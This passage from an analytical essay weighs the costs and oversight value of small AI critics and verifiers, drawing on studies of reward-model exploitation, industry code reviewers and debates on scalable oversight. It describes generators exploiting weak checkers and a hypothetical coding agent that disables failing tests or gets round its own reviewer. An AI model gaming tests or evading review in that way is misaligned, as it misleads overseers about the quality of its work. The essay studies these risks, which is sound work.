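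The ceiling is lower when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose the generator's 30% accuracy comes from solving half the questions 60% of the time and the other half never. The ceiling is then 86% on the first half and zero on the second, or 43% overall. If the generator can't solve a question, sampling until an answer passes will always return a wrong one.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this with two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger hidden set to determine which solutions were really correct. In one exercise, the program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

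When weaker models' solutions passed the tests, they were more often wrong. For some models, even unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The wrong solutions that passed were also less readable, for example in their variable names. People wrote these tests, which never rejected a correct solution, so a small critic that judges code by reading it might do worse.

The researchers then scored a correct solution as 1 and a wrong one that passed as −4. The best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when they treated computing as free. Easy problems get a passing solution within a few attempts, so further attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for a wrong solution is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

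### Remedies and what they cost

A larger critic is harder to exploit, but it loses the resource savings of a small one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that training a high-quality reward model takes resources similar to those for a base language model. A small critic that reasons at length can take as much compute to run as a larger one. Liu, Yu and colleagues used as many machines for their reasoning judges as for training the generator, because the judge had to grade every answer.

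Several critics are harder to exploit than one, though *From Curiosity to Caution* cites evidence that combining reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it. Ten critics with 7 billion parameters each also take as much computation per token as one with 70 billion. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced the computation needed by compressing Weaver's combined verifiers into one small model, but they did not train a generator against it.

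A developer can instead keep the critic small and retrain it as the generator changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add β · d · log k to the final quality, so four stages would add twice as much as two. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good on its stage as the original was on the first.

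Reddy M and Karmakar tested retraining a critic on the results of running programs. A search made small changes to a candidate program over 250 steps, each time moving to the version the critic scored highest. With a fixed critic, the true score reached 0.18. When they retrained the critic every 25 steps, using 250 program runs in all, it reached 0.30. Choosing by running every candidate gave 0.87, so a simple critic did much worse even when retrained on fresh data.

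In another experiment, a generator trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model lost 90% of its true reward. Retraining that model on real test results for a tenth of the data left the true reward six times as high as with the fixed one, and worked better than retraining it on the same number of labels from a language-model judge. The critic stays cheap to run, but someone has to supply real test results throughout training. This costs far more if each result needs an hour of an expert's time than if a program can produce it.

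Those labels are more useful on the answers the critic currently rates highest. In the program searches, 150 such labels improved the critic more than 1,500 labels on random programs did. The advantage disappeared on real code with a very weak critic, whose top-rated answers were not informative. Adjusting the critic's scores to be right on average takes even fewer resources, but it can't improve selection because the same answer still ranks highest.

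Running code and checking proofs avoid much of the problem. Stroebl and colleagues point out that with a sound proof checker, more samples can only help. Running code is nearly as good if the tests are thorough. Most of these checks cost less to run than a small language model, so they can keep the saving, but they replace the critic's judgement and don't exist for most work. Hand-written rules cover a little more of that work, but V and colleagues observe that they take a long time to write and can reject equivalent answers, such as "120 minutes" where the rule expects "2 hours".

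The cheapest remedy is to optimise less. A developer can choose among ten answers instead of a thousand, or stop training before true quality falls. This keeps the saving but gives up some of the possible gain. To know where to stop, the developer still needs some trustworthy labels, especially for the highest-scoring answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking those answers against independent ground truth before deploying a selection system. A developer can also keep one checker out of training so that the generator never learns its weaknesses. OpenAI uses different checkers for training and deployment.

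## When a critic pays for itself

A critic pays for itself if it costs less in total than switching to a larger model that gives equally good results. The larger model's cost is fairly easy to work out because most of it is the extra price per task. The critic's cost has more parts, and running the critic is often one of the smallest.

| Item | What the buyer pays for | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Collecting wrong answers and getting people or tests to label them | Before the first task |
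| Upkeep | New labels and a new test of the critic | Each time the generator changes |
| Critic runs | Reading the answer and commenting on it | Every answer |
| Revisions | A second answer from the generator | Every flagged answer |
| Delay | Time that users or other programs spend waiting | Every answer, and longer for flagged ones |
| Human time | Working out whether a complaint is true | Every flag that a person reads |
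| False alarms | Correct answers spoiled, and reviewers who stop reading the comments | Every false complaint |

### An illustrative break-even

Suppose a company's current model costs $0.10 a task and a larger one costs $0.30. A critic costs $0.01 per answer and flags 44% of answers, which is the rate for the critic in the earlier example when the generator is 60% accurate. Each revision costs another $0.10. The average cost of a task with the critic is then

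0.10 + 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.10 = $0.154

This is $0.146 less per task than the larger model. If the critic cost $200,000 to build, it breaks even after about 1.37 million tasks, which takes about 14 months at 100,000 tasks a month, or six weeks at a million. If a new generator later requires $50,000 of fresh labels and testing, the company needs about 340,000 more tasks to recover that.

Revisions cost more than four times as much as the critic. A critic that cost nothing to run would raise the saving only from $0.146 to $0.156. If the generator revised every answer instead of only the flagged ones, the saving would fall to $0.09, and breaking even would take 2.2 million tasks.

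The calculation assumes equal quality. In the earlier example the critic raised accuracy from 60% to 73.6%, so the larger model would have to score 73.6% too. The matched-budget studies show that a buyer has to test whether it does. If the larger model scores one percentage point higher than that, and each wrong answer costs the company more than $14.60, it is the better buy despite its price.

The example also leaves out human time. The saving is $0.33 per flagged answer, which pays for 20 seconds of work at $60 an hour. If a person has to read every flag, the saving on computing is unlikely to cover their time. To pay for itself, the critic would have to save people time elsewhere or prevent expensive mistakes.

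A critic adds delay, which could make a chat assistant too slow to use but makes no difference to a job that runs overnight. If writing or revising an answer takes 30 seconds and critiquing it takes 3, a user waits 33 seconds for an answer that passes and 63 for one that needs a revision.

### Falling prices

A company that plans to recover the cost of a critic over a year is assuming that the larger model will stay expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of achieving a given benchmark score in science questions, maths and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The estimate covers only models for which no earlier model was both cheaper and better at the time of release.

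If prices fall by a factor of F each year, a threefold price gap closes in log 3 / log F years, which is about eight months when F is 5 and about six when F is 10. By then the company could buy the larger model's performance for the $0.10 it pays today. The critic would lose its advantage sooner, because the system with the critic costs $0.154 and the larger model's performance would fall to that price in three and a half to five months.

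This assumes that the company keeps its current generator at its current price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides some support for that assumption, since it reports that the posted prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Most of the improvement came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price. To benefit, a company has to change generators, then retest its critic and perhaps retrain it.

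Zhu's estimate of the overall rate of price decline is much lower than that of Gundlach and colleagues. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of ability based on 4,605 benchmark scores, and found that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The whole decline came in 2025, and this price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but they are a weak test because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement, in July or August 2026, to every earlier month. At the other extreme, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the fall at 13-fold a year in September 2026.

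The answer depends heavily on which estimate is used. The table applies each estimate to the example, assuming that the critic system's cost stays at $0.154, the price of the larger model's level of performance falls at a steady rate, and the company handles the same number of tasks every month.

| Yearly price fall | Months until the larger model's performance costs $0.10 | Months until the critic saves nothing | Tasks a month needed to recover $200,000 |
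|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu) | 26 | 16 | 200,000 |
| Fivefold (Gundlach and colleagues, low) | 8 | 5 | 620,000 |
| Tenfold (Gundlach and colleagues, high) | 6 | 3.5 | 890,000 |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI) | 5 | 3 | 990,000 |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Gundlach and colleagues mostly follow the best-value models, while Zhu's index averages all models on sale. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability. Its price fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level, and a fivefold fall would be 80%. The studies also cover different periods, and Gundlach and colleagues' study ends before the flat months of 2026.

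Prices also fall at different rates for different kinds of work. In the science test, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A critic for undemanding work may therefore keep its advantage longer than one that competes with last year's best model. A company that always wants the newest and best model doesn't save money by waiting, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

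Given this uncertainty, a critic that pays for itself within three or four months is a reasonably safe purchase, but one that needs two years is risky because prices may change before then. The cheapest way to shorten the payback period is to avoid spending the $200,000, for example by prompting an existing model to act as the critic.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI has published the fullest account of how a developer weighs these costs in practice. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the pull request reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of the models behind Codex, its coding agent. The paper's figures are the company's own.

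The developers wanted the reviewer to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the chance that it is wrong. C_saved is what a correct comment saves, and C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong one, such as an unnecessary change to the code. C_human verification is the cost of having a person check the comment, which applies whether or not the comment is right.

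Suppose that checking a comment takes ten minutes of a developer's time, worth $10, and that a false alarm does another $20 of damage. A comment is worth making if

P(correct) > (10 + 20) / (C_saved + 20)

To justify flagging a bug that would cost $200 to fix later, the reviewer needs to be only 14% sure, compared with 75% for a bug that would cost $20. Flagging a problem isn't worth it if doing so saves only $5, even if the reviewer is certainly right, because checking the report costs $10. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

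This formula has no penalty for missed bugs, since a comment the reviewer never makes scores zero. A comparison with a larger generator would need to include the cost of the bugs the reviewer misses.

OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall in exchange for higher precision (the share of comments that are right). Trębacz and colleagues argue that defences often fail because people stop using impractical ones, and that developers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer. High recall doesn't help if developers have stopped using the tool. Users can adjust the balance with written instructions, which can ask for anything from only the most critical problems to everything the reviewer can find.

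Earlier code-review models usually read only the changed lines and sometimes a little of the surrounding code, which is fast but misses how the change affects the rest of the program. With that limited view, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also many false ones. When researchers let it read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it for review improved it further. They say the research behind CriticGPT shaped their methods but suited simpler tasks and was not fit for deployment.

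Developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes alone, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% for code written by people. A change is only a rough sign that a comment was right, because developers can accept bad advice or ignore good advice. If these rates are roughly accurate, then by the formula and the costs above, a correct comment must save at least $37 on human-written code, and $45 on Codex's, for commenting to be worthwhile.

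The researchers also varied how much reasoning the reviewer could do before commenting. The reviewer still found a large share of the known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used to write the code. They think this is because checking a change takes less searching than writing one. But as they cut the token budget, recall fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

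The known bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people then confirmed. The test therefore leaves out any bug the earlier reviewer missed, so real recall could be much lower. It also doesn't count new bugs that the reviewer being tested finds when it has more time.

A larger budget helped mainly by improving calibration and reducing false alarms, which may justify the extra computing. At the costs above, each false comment wastes $30, so a company could spend several dollars on computing to avoid one and still lower its total cost.

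OpenAI's separate checkers for training and deployment have opposite priorities. The training checker can be oversensitive, because no person has to read its output and the generator may learn a bad habit from a missed mistake. It can also use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to infer the developer's intent from incomplete instructions, and false alarms make the developer trust it less. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both could harm both, for example if the generator learns an overcautious style that satisfies the checker. A buyer who wants a critic for both purposes should therefore expect to pay for two.

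OpenAI's reviewer and generator are the same underlying model, so the reviewer is cheap because it uses few tokens, not because it is small. In the break-even example, a critic that costs a tenth as much as the generator could be a tenth of the size or the same model using a tenth of the tokens. OpenAI's experience supports the second kind. Using the same model also means that the reviewer may share the generator's blind spots, and Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model is learning to get round its own checks. They have no direct measure of this, but they think the reviewer's results on Codex's code and on human code are similar enough to suggest that it hasn't happened so far.

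### Running costs at Cloudflare and OpenHands

The internet company Cloudflare reports in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) that its AI reviewer carried out 131,246 reviews in its first 30 days, at an average cost of $1.19 each. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, whereas engineers had often waited hours for a first review from a colleague.

Each proposed change went through an average of 2.7 reviews, because the system reviews the code again whenever the engineer updates it. Reviewing each change cost about $3.25, and the month's total was about $156,000. At $100 an hour, $3.25 pays for about two minutes of an engineer's time.

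The system uses a program to sort changes by size and by whether they touch security-sensitive files. Two models review a trivial change, at an average cost of $0.20, and at least seven review a large or sensitive one, at $1.68. Mid-priced models check code quality, security and performance, and a cheaper one, Kimi K2.5, checks documentation. One of the most expensive models then removes duplicates and false alarms, rates how serious the remaining problems are, and writes the final comment.

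The expensive models account for 52% of the spending. Cloudflare could have used a cheap model for the final stage, but considers that stage the hardest job in the system. A small critic can therefore list possible faults cheaply, but making the list short and reliable enough for engineers may take a much stronger model. Kimi runs on Cloudflare's own computers, and the accounts record its cost as zero. Another company would have to pay for the roughly 90,000 tokens it reads per review.

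The reviewer reports an average of 1.2 problems per review, deliberately few. Cloudflare found that the most useful part of the instructions was the list of things not to mention, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Even so, the system reported about three problems per change, including some repeated because nobody had fixed them. If engineers spent two minutes on each, their time would cost about $11 per change, more than three times as much as the computing.

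Engineers overrode the system on only 0.6% of changes, but Cloudflare set it to lean towards approval, and a single warning doesn't block a change. The figure shows that engineers seldom needed to force a change through. It is weak evidence of how many of the 159,103 reported problems were real, or of how many bugs the system missed. Cloudflare says that the reviewer often struggles with a program's overall design, effects on other systems and bugs that depend on timing, and that it doesn't replace human review.

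OpenHands, which sells coding agents, uses a small model at an earlier stage. The company's *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a model that reads a record of what the agent did and scores the attempt, usually within about a second. OpenHands calls this model a critic, though it is a verifier by the definitions used here. The agent can use the score to stop, try again, or choose among several attempts.

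The company tested it on coding tasks where some of the agent's attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Picking one of eight attempts at random gave a success rate of 57.9%, and picking the one with the highest score gave 73.8%. Accepting the first attempt to score above a threshold did slightly better, at 17.7 points above random, and needed 1.35 attempts on average. At $0.10 per attempt, this cuts the generator's cost from $0.80 to about $0.14. The gain across all tasks would be smaller, since no verifier can help when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

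OpenHands also found that critics trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than guessing on customers' real work. Given one good attempt and one bad one, they scored the good one higher only 45% to 48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on real sessions raised this to 58% when the label was whether someone merged the code, and to 69% when it was whether the code survived afterwards. Only about 4% of the real sessions had a survival label, so the company also used a list of 24 visible signs of trouble, such as misunderstanding the request, to learn from the rest. Benchmark data is the cheapest kind because tests label each attempt automatically, but a buyer who budgets for it may later have to pay for more expensive data from real sessions.

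The company's other reviewer comments on pull requests. Wang and Smith report in *The Verification Stack* that it published more than 1,000 reviews over six months in one of OpenHands' own code repositories, and that the average time to merge a change fell by 58%. They had no comparison group, so other changes in the company's work may explain part of the fall. They also say that the reviewer's precision is approaching that of people. But a language model scored the reviews and counted any with no suggestions as perfectly precise, which favours a reviewer that makes few suggestions.

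### Judgements for a fraction of a cent

In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe released Jev, a model that makes checking far cheaper still. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives the price as $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output, and the response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds. These are a vendor's claims, since Almeida founded the company, and he concedes that he can't prove the price isn't subsidised.

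Jev takes information and a question from a program and returns a probability for yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score. It doesn't write text, so it is a verifier and can't give a generator feedback on what to fix. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* reports that it can accept at most 64,000 tokens at once and that irrelevant information makes it less accurate. These limits would make it hard to use for reviewing a whole codebase.

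Outside users have confirmed that it is cheap. In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, a developer writing as paddo (2026) used it to check 9,081 doubtful product matches that people would never have finished reviewing, which took 13 minutes and cost 32 cents. In *Stop asking the reasoning model to decide everything*, Jeremy Daly made 23 calls for a total of about a tenth of a cent.

Its accuracy is less clear. TypeSafe advertises Jev as up to 193 times faster and 444 times cheaper than leading language models at similar levels of intelligence, but paddo and Daly point out that TypeSafe's tests measure agreement with other models' answers, not correctness. Paddo adds that TypeSafe has published no evidence that Jev's probabilities match how often it is right. When Daly sent the same request three times, Jev made the same choice each time, but its confidence ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. His program sent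 anything below 0.80 to a person, so the lowest-confidence answer only just avoided review.

In the break-even example, even a perfect model at this price would change little. Reading 1,500 tokens would cost less than a hundredth of a cent, so replacing the $0.01 critic with Jev would cut the cost per task from $0.154 to about $0.144. The company would still pay for revisions, and the generator would have to revise without comments. A very cheap verifier is more valuable where nobody would otherwise check, as with paddo's product matches, or where a program must make thousands of small decisions while an agent is working.

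### Human review as the bottleneck

In most of these cases, people's time costs more than the computing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that produced much more code without a matching increase in reviewers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

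It reached the target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |

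The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after the researchers adjusted for size and author.

Other evidence suggests this company is not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI and reports that people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) finds the same pressure across organisations and warns that it can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

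The company's figures allow a rough comparison of a critic and a larger generator when people are the main expense. He and colleagues report that spending on Claude Code, the company's main coding tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At about 44 pull requests per developer per month, the April figure is around $19 per pull request. A generator three times as expensive would add $38 per pull request, so if people's time costs $100 an hour, it would have to save 23 minutes per pull request to be worth buying. A reviewer that costs as much as Cloudflare's would have to save two minutes.

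A critic can meet that target by helping people review faster or by replacing some of their reviews. The small experiment by Tufano and colleagues did not find that reviews got faster. The company in He and colleagues' study mostly replaced reviews, and late in the period it began letting some changes through on automatic approval alone.

So far the company has no clear sign that its code got worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss unnoticed bugs, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. If such problems appear later, they should count against the critic too, and the company may be slow to find them because it has stopped reading a third of its changes.

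## Whether better output means better oversight

The software company that tripled its pull requests has no clear sign that its code got worse, yet people there review a much smaller share of it. Quality can evidently hold up while oversight shrinks. The hope that critics will make AI safer at no extra cost assumes that the two go together:

1. Critics make a model's output better.
2. Companies therefore adopt critics without any pressure from regulators or safety researchers.
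3. Once companies use critics, people learn more about what the models do and where they go wrong.
4. Oversight therefore improves, and nobody pays an alignment tax.

The claim about quality holds for some critics, mainly trained ones working on tasks with checkable answers, but it holds less well as the generator improves. The claim about adoption also has some support, since GitHub, Cloudflare and OpenAI all offer or use AI reviewers for code. But a company that trained its generator on a critic's comments, as Jin and colleagues did, could keep much of the improvement without running the critic, and there would then be no critiques for anyone to read.

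### A negative alignment tax

The Alignment Forum's account of the alignment tax describes a best case in which making a system safe requires no sacrifice. A 2024 essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, proposes an even better case, in which the properties that make a system safe also make it more capable. It argues that companies stand to earn so much from more capable AI that they will build it whatever safety researchers advise. Ideally, a safety technique would improve performance so much that competitors would have to use it to keep up.

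The essay's main example is RLHF. The leading developers adopted it because it made their models more useful, and it also made them less likely to produce dangerous or abusive text. The essay cites a 2022 Anthropic finding that this kind of training made large models more capable, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability.

Two other examples are closer to critics. One is rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. The essay credits this method for the gains in ability and safety of OpenAI's o1, though a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not confirmed using it to train o1. The other is debate between models, where more persuasive debaters helped less expert models identify the truth.

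The writers call the idea speculative and warn against passing off capability gains as safety work. They also surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The survey shows that researchers take the idea seriously, but not that any given technique advances both capabilities and alignment.

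One commenter objected that a technique with two uses is not a safety gain in itself. For example, a developer can have an agent consider before each action whether it will work, whether it is ethical, or both, but including the ethical check takes slightly longer. The same is true of a critic that looks for bugs. If it also has to look for signs that an agent hid a failed test or used access that nobody had granted, it needs more tokens and training data and will raise more false alarms, and many customers would never notice the difference.

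The writers replied that some techniques inherently improve capability. A written critique arguably belongs in this group, because the comments that help the generator fix its output can also help a person see what was wrong. But the training methods behind the best small critics, such as CTRL and RCO, reward a comment only for the revision it leads to, so a comment can earn a reward even if people can't understand it or it is false.

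Another commenter argued that an agent will be worse at achieving one goal if it also has to serve another. Rosenblatt, the chief executive of AE Studio, replied that developers could build other people's interests into the agent's own goal, and that many social skills may depend on this. The equivalent for a critic would be a reward for helping both the generator and a human reader. Such a critic could be better at both, but if the generator and the reader need different comments, a company that cares only about revisions will do better with a critic trained only for revisions.

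A company may also choose a cheaper way to improve capability. Suppose a million dollars would raise accuracy by three points if spent on a critic and by five if spent on a larger model. The critic improves the product, but choosing it means giving up two points of accuracy, which a commenter on the essay would count as an alignment tax. The writers replied that some safety techniques may be the most cost-effective way to improve certain abilities. Whether critics are among them depends on the generator, the task and the price of the next model, so the tax could change from negative to positive from one year to the next.

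Even a lasting gain in usefulness might not make the future safer. Another commenter observed that safety work can improve today's systems while a safe and very powerful system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. The writers agreed and said they were interested only in techniques that would draw developers away from the dangerous approaches.

### Oversight research as capability research

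David Krueger, an AI researcher, regards scalable oversight as mostly capability research rather than safety research, because a method for supervising work that people can't judge makes it possible to train AI for that work. People often explain the need for such methods with the example of an AI chief executive, whose decisions nobody could judge unaided. Krueger thinks developers should not be trying to build one. He would have them train AI to do simpler tasks reliably, ones that people can judge for themselves or with conventional tools, and build broad agreement against anything more ambitious.

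A critic for ordinary code is a milder case, because a programmer with enough time could judge each function. But the critic still lets a company give an agent more work than its staff could check.

Krueger's deeper objection is that the argument for safety is circular. If people conclude that a powerful system is safe after examining it with an AI assistant, their conclusion depends on the assistant. Someone then has to show that the assistant is safe, and using another assistant to do so raises the same question again. A proof by induction avoids this problem by starting from a case proved separately. Krueger doesn't think anyone has yet built a safe assistant to serve as that starting case.

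One reply to Krueger was that the danger comes from a system's capabilities, not from the job people give it. If a model can run a company and secretly has its own goals, refusing to make it chief executive offers little protection. On this view, the main risk comes from training larger models, and making a model of a fixed size more useful is a plausible way to reduce that risk.

That reply favours critics only if companies use them instead of larger models. If a developer delays its next big training run by a year because it can use a critic instead, the most capable model may be less dangerous during that year. Adding a critic to the larger model has no such benefit, and income from the better product could pay for an even larger run. Krueger answered that limits on model size and limits on ambitious tasks need not compete, because both would depend on people being worried enough about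 AI to coordinate.

Others say that companies will build such tools anyway. Krueger accepts that this argument can justify some research but urges extreme caution in using it, because one person's choices can sometimes change what a field considers normal. Another commenter used the same prediction to argue against working on oversight, saying that safety researchers can leave superhuman supervision to companies if profit already gives them a strong reason to develop it. Companies have built code reviewers for commercial reasons, but they have less reason to pay for the parts of oversight that don't improve the product. Safety researchers could concentrate on those parts.

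Krueger also suggests a way to use AI help that avoids some of the circularity. People would judge a system once without AI and once with it, and the developer would deploy the system only if they found it safe both times. A bad assistant could raise false concerns, but it could not talk people out of concerns they had already formed on their own. This works only while people can still judge the system unaided.

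### Faults that the critic fixes before anyone sees them

Suppose a coding agent often disables tests that its program fails. A critic detects a disabled test, the agent restores it and repairs the program, and the customer receives sound code. But if the developer never sees the first draft, nobody learns that the agent disables tests, and it may keep doing so wherever the critic doesn't check.

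A commenter on the negative-tax essay similarly complained that RLHF trains models to avoid behaviour that people can recognise as bad, so the visible signs of a problem disappear whether or not the problem does. The writers replied that without such training, models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or bombs. This is a good defence of RLHF as a way to prevent harm, but it doesn't address the complaint that people have lost a source of information.

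A made-up example shows how output can improve while a reviewer catches a smaller share of its faults. A model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are faulty, and a reviewer who reads them all spots half of the faulty ones. The company then adds a critic that flags 120 of the faulty answers, and the model repairs 100 of those before the reviewer sees them. The faults in the 100 remaining are subtler, so the reviewer spots only 30% of them.

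Alternatively, the critic's comments go to the reviewer, and the main model revises nothing. The reviewer confirms 100 of the 120 faults the critic flagged and spots 30% of the 80 it missed. The table does not include false alarms.

| Arrangement | Faulty answers at review | Faults the reviewer learns of | Faulty answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Model revises before review | 100 | 30 | 70 |
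| Model revises, and the reviewer stops checking | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Comments go to the reviewer | 200 | 124 | 76 |

Revising answers before review lets slightly fewer faulty ones through than informing the reviewer does. But the reviewer learns of only 30 faults instead of 124, and may think the model is much more reliable than it is. If the reviewer then stops checking, the company approves as many faulty answers as it did with no critic, and nobody learns of any of the 200.

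The company could get both benefits by saving every first draft with the critic's comments and paying someone to read a sample. Storage is cheap, but the reading takes a skilled person's time and doesn't improve the answers customers have already received, so a company that bought the critic to improve quality may well skip it.

### People's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Sending the comments to a person helps only if the person can tell good comments from bad ones. Jain and colleagues measured this in their fact-checking experiment. They split the raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others each saw a different selection of the AI's output. The table covers the 280 difficult sentences, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time.

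| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

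Raters accepted the AI's mistakes even though the instructions warned them in several places that it could mislead them. If those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 70% of the time overall, close to the rate for unaided raters, they must have judged only about 45% of the sentences correctly when the AI was wrong. That would be worse than chance, whereas without the AI they would have been right more than half the time.

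If raters reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, then once it was right about three-quarters of the time, showing them its reasoning and verdict would lead to higher average accuracy than showing only the evidence. A company that just wants accurate labels might then show everything. But for oversight, a person is most valuable when the AI is wrong, and seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict makes people less accurate in those cases.

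Raters who saw two opposing cases did not repeat the AI's mistakes, but they also gained nothing when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have ignored the AI. They also cite earlier research in which people relied less blindly on advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. That is easy to arrange in code review, but it takes more of the reviewer's time.

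A critic usually writes several comments on a longer piece of work, so scientific peer review is a closer comparison than fact-checkers' short verdicts on single sentences. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The highest-rated human reviewers' points were correct 92.3% of the time, and three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower. But the AI reviewers raised more significant issues, and one of them, GPT-5.2, did better than the highest-rated human on overall quality. An editor who used these AI reviews would receive more important criticisms, but would have to allow for about one point in six being wrong.

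Omissions are harder for a reader to notice. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. But 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. These people could compare the AI's review with human ones, whereas someone with only the AI's review might take its thoroughness as a sign that nothing was missing.

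A shared critique may also make reviewers' judgements more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small test in which four people read the same AI critique and then rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the four to a middling view or corrected some eccentric ratings, and four people are too few to tell which. If it anchored them, a company that shows several reviewers the same critique would get something closer to one opinion than to several independent ones.

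Some people disregard the critic. Reviewers interviewed for *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) often found the feedback generic or shallow. One looked at it and then ignored it, and others resented having a machine second-guess their judgement. A company could therefore report that all its reviewers have a critic even though some of them learn nothing from it.

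The AI reviewer at OpenAI reads every internal pull request, and Trębacz and colleagues have begun to see developers rely on it for verification. Developers may take its approval to mean that code is safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks how often problems remain after review and says over-reliance is not yet a prominent problem, but this measure can include only problems that someone eventually notices.

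Checking a critic's comments takes effort even for experts. Trębacz and colleagues describe cases in which a developer thought a comment was wrong and found only after an hour's investigation that it was right. A reviewer with six minutes for each change can't do that and has to either trust the critic or ignore it.

### Blind spots in common

A person who relies on a critic tends to miss the faults that it misses. Suppose that a critic misses 30% of faults and a reviewer working alone misses 50%. If the reviewer still checks everything and their misses are independent of the critic's, only 15% of faults get past both. If the reviewer looks only at what the critic flagged, at least 30% get through. Even people who mean to do a full review may come to focus on what the critic flagged, as the programmers in Tufano and colleagues' study did when they started from GPT-4's comments.

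The critic and the generator may also share blind spots from the start, especially if they are the same model, as at OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues point out that such a model might write code that gets past its own review without being trained to.

Shared blind spots reduce what a clean review can tell anyone. If 20% of answers are faulty, and a critic flags 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, the chance that an unflagged answer is faulty is

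0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 10%

The clean review has halved the risk. If the critic flags only 20% of the faulty answers because it misses the same errors as the generator, the risk is about 18%, barely lower than before the review. Both reviews look the same, so a reviewer who knows only that the critic approved the answer can't tell how much reassurance to take from it.

Pairing models from different families, as GitHub does, may help, but the models may still make the same mistakes because developers train on much of the same public text.

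### What a small, separate critic could add

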